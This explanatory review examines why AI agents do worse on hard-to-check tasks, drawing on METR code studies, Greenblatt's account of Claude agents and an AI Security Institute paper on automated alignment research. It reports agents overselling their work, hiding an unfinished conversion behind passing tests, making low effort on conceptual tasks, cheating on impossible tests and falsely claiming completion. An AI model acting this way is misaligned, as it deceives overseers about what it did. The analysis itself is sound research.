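This finding comes from a pilot assessment in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. The companies could redact information or withdraw without explanation. The pilot was meant to judge whether agents could start running without people's knowledge or permission, not to explain why they are better at some tasks. Strategic decisions also differ from reimplementing software in ways other than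 how easy they are to verify.

*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examines more directly why AI agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others. Its author tested several explanations by analyzing transcripts of agents working on benchmark tasks, and found little or no support for them. The author mostly blames the method and the data, but has become more doubtful that simple, measurable properties of a task can describe the pattern.

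### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a closer comparison, because automated tests can check a code change and an experienced developer can judge the same change as a whole. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between twenty minutes and four hours. The agent couldn't see the developers' tests, so it couldn't write code merely to pass them. It passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). The researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to use.

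All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used a larger sample and better judges. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's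 approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

On this adjusted scale, approval averaged 24 points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points below without the adjustment. Even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which are faults the tests were supposed to catch.

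Training on automatic checks is a plausible cause of the agents' poor documentation, and METR had raised this possibility in 2025. But neither comparison included the same model without such training, which might have written even worse documentation. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually do.

Difficulty doesn't explain the smaller faults very well. A model that can write the algorithm can presumably also describe it, and METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems. The agents seem to have had the ability but not used it by default. This fits the economic model in which effort moves to rewarded qualities, but it also fits the simpler explanation that nobody had told the agents what these maintainers wanted.

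Comparisons between successive models give less support to the economic explanation. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't score. Across all five models, adjusted approval rose about ten points a year more slowly than the pass rate. That difference shrank to four points, with a standard error of twelve, when the researchers counted only models that were the best available at release. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025, so the gap for current agents may be quite different.

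### Overselling and low effort

The most detailed account of AI agents on work that has no tests at all is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He ran no experiment and drew on his own experience, mostly of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. He warns that his way of using the models probably makes their faults more common and easier to see.

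Greenblatt reports that agents often stopped early, claimed to have finished, and played down or left out what had gone wrong. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle operations asynchronously and be interrupted. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The agent called this an "additive approach" and didn't acknowledge until he asked directly that it hadn't done the conversion.

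He also reports that models "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks, where automatic scoring doesn't help. Of his observations, this is the closest to a streetlight effect, but he gives far fewer examples of it than of overselling.

His main explanation for the overselling is that developers do train on hard-to-check tasks but grade them poorly. If a grader notices visible failures but misses omissions, an agent gets more reward for skipping a difficult step and not mentioning it than for attempting the step and failing. Such training rewards apparent success instead of checkability. A reward that depended on checking the work would have penalized the claim that the conversion was finished.

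Greenblatt expects the low effort to have "partly separate causes" but doesn't say what they are. In a note about unfinished work on large, loosely specified tasks, he suggests that a model may be "lazy" on the parts that no program could grade in training. If the same is true of conceptual work, the low effort comes from a lack of reward, and checking the other parts more strictly wouldn't help.

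Other users told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He guesses that Anthropic's models have had more training on tasks that are hard to grade, which made them better at those tasks but also more likely to mislead. This is secondhand, but it suggests that developers have to choose between leaving hard-to-check work out of training, which produces a less capable model, and including it with a weak grader, which produces one that exaggerates.

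Some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability, and Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell which ones do. He notes that agents usually admitted an omission as soon as he asked, so they could recognize it. One commenter on his post thought he had been too lenient, because everything he described would follow if the agents were simply doing whatever training had rewarded. Another thought lack of ability was the more dangerous problem, because developers might fix the overselling and still have models whose honest solutions to hard problems only look good. A third expected automated research to contain a lot of cheating but also real progress.

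A second AI can catch many of these faults if it is told what to look for. Greenblatt estimates that he resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one by using reviewers and prompts designed for the particular fault. But reviewers also accepted misleading write-ups, sometimes even when he had told them to look for that exact kind of cheating. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the faults he saw will be much rarer within a year on tasks like his, but he thinks similar faults will very likely persist where experts disagree.

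### Research tasks without clear criteria

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan to have AI agents research how to make later, more capable systems safe. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Disagreement among experts is central to their argument.

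Tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognize a picture of a bus, though they can't say exactly what makes it one. The argument here is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a system that nobody can yet safely deploy.

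If developers train an agent on human approval for work that is hard to check, errors that reviewers catch lower the reward and become rarer. The errors that remain tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice. This training therefore favors judgments that reviewers find convincing, whereas a strict check might favor avoiding hard-to-check judgments.

Even correct research can support a wrong conclusion if nobody weighs it properly. Suppose, for example, that a developer thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being safe. Ten papers test it, and each has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 40% chance if it isn't. If all ten are reassuring and their errors are independent, the chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a mistaken assumption, which would give each an 80% chance of a reassuring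 result even if the system is unsafe. Ten reassuring results would then leave about a 9% chance that the system is unsafe. A reviewer who checked each paper separately could miss the difference, because it depends on how the papers are related.

Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment. They cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These results show that current models can misreport their work, but not that reviewers would overlook the errors, since the testers knew the tasks were impossible.

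Human researchers make undetected errors too. Physicists long accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiment and theory persuaded them otherwise. Researchers in most fields eventually correct such mistakes by trying things out, but Bowkis and colleagues think deploying an unsafe AI system could cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed the error. Their argument is therefore weaker for ordinary advice, where people can often discover a bad recommendation without suffering serious harm.

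### Whether skill carries over from checkable tasks

Developers might not need to grade hard-to-check work if training on checkable tasks also improved models' judgment. A model that learns to plan, test its assumptions and abandon a bad approach while solving math problems could use those habits elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will be enough. They attribute models' writing skill to training on human or AI feedback about similar tasks, which works because people can judge writing fairly well.

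Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured this kind of transfer under controlled conditions. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had not yet had this kind of training. Each copy was trained on 5,000 prompts, which were competition math problems, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward was either a check of the final answer or the score of a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns show how often a judge model picked the trained model's answers on two sets of open-ended requests.

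| Training prompts | Reward | Math test, MATH500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Check | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Preferences | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Check | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Preferences | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Check for math, preferences for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
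| Half math, half chat | Preferences | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Preferences | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on math problems with checkable answers considerably improved a model's responses to open-ended requests. The gain was 45% as large as the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, didn't close the gap with chat training either, scoring only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0% on Arena-Hard.

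The two rows for questions from many subjects give the clearest evidence about the reward, because nothing else differs between them. Replacing the check with the preference score raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 12.7 points and left the math score about the same. The check had therefore failed to reward some qualities that the model could have learned from the same questions. With math problems, the same change raised the win rate by only 4.4 points, presumably because their solutions vary less in qualities other than correctness.

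Some of the transfer may just be the model learning to answer a request instead of continuing its text, which almost any training that rewards complete answers could teach. Pyatkin and colleagues started from a model already trained as an assistant, and when they rewarded only checkable constraints, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell. Their constraints also had little to do with the quality of an answer, whereas a math check rewards sound reasoning.

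The judge may also have favored the preference-trained models, since it was a language model making the same kind of comparison used to train them. Length and formatting don't explain the result. With both held constant on Arena-Hard, the model trained on chat still scored 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for the one trained on math with checked answers. But Yin and colleagues tested single replies, not agents, and people can judge most chat replies easily, so the experiment can't settle whether training on checkable tasks improves strategic judgment.

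Developers have other ways to reward open-ended work, including the rubrics discussed earlier. *Writing-Zero* (2025) proposes training a model to critique and compare pieces of creative writing, then using its verdicts as the reward for a writing model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) similarly proposes learning a reward that recognizes expert writing. So a task that no program can score may still be rewarded, and the judge determines whether the reward favors good work or merely impressive work.

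### Whether a checkability reward explains the gap

Rewarding models for passing checks probably explains part of the gap, mainly because of what it fails to teach. Using the same questions, Yin and colleagues got better open-ended answers by rewarding preferred responses than by rewarding responses that passed a check. METR's agents wrote code that worked but lacked the documentation maintainers needed. Neither result suggests that training on checks made a model's judgment worse.

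Overselling seems to have a different cause. If Greenblatt is right, agents oversell because graders reward the appearance of success, so better checks should reduce it. For strategic and conceptual work, difficulty remains a serious alternative explanation. People also find such decisions hard, and they learn slowly when they seldom find out whether they were right. None of this evidence compares checkable and uncheckable tasks that are equally difficult for human experts.

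Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research judgment against known answers by using projects completed after an agent's training data ends. A developer could train one copy of an agent only on checkable tasks and another, with the same amount of computation, on a mixture that included expert-graded research. Experts who knew how the projects had turned out could then compare both copies' decisions with those of the starting model. If the first copy did worse than the starting model, training on checkable tasks would have damaged its judgment. If it improved but the second improved more, the main problem would be the lack of reward for research judgment. If neither improved, the difficulty of the work or poor grading would be the more likely explanation.
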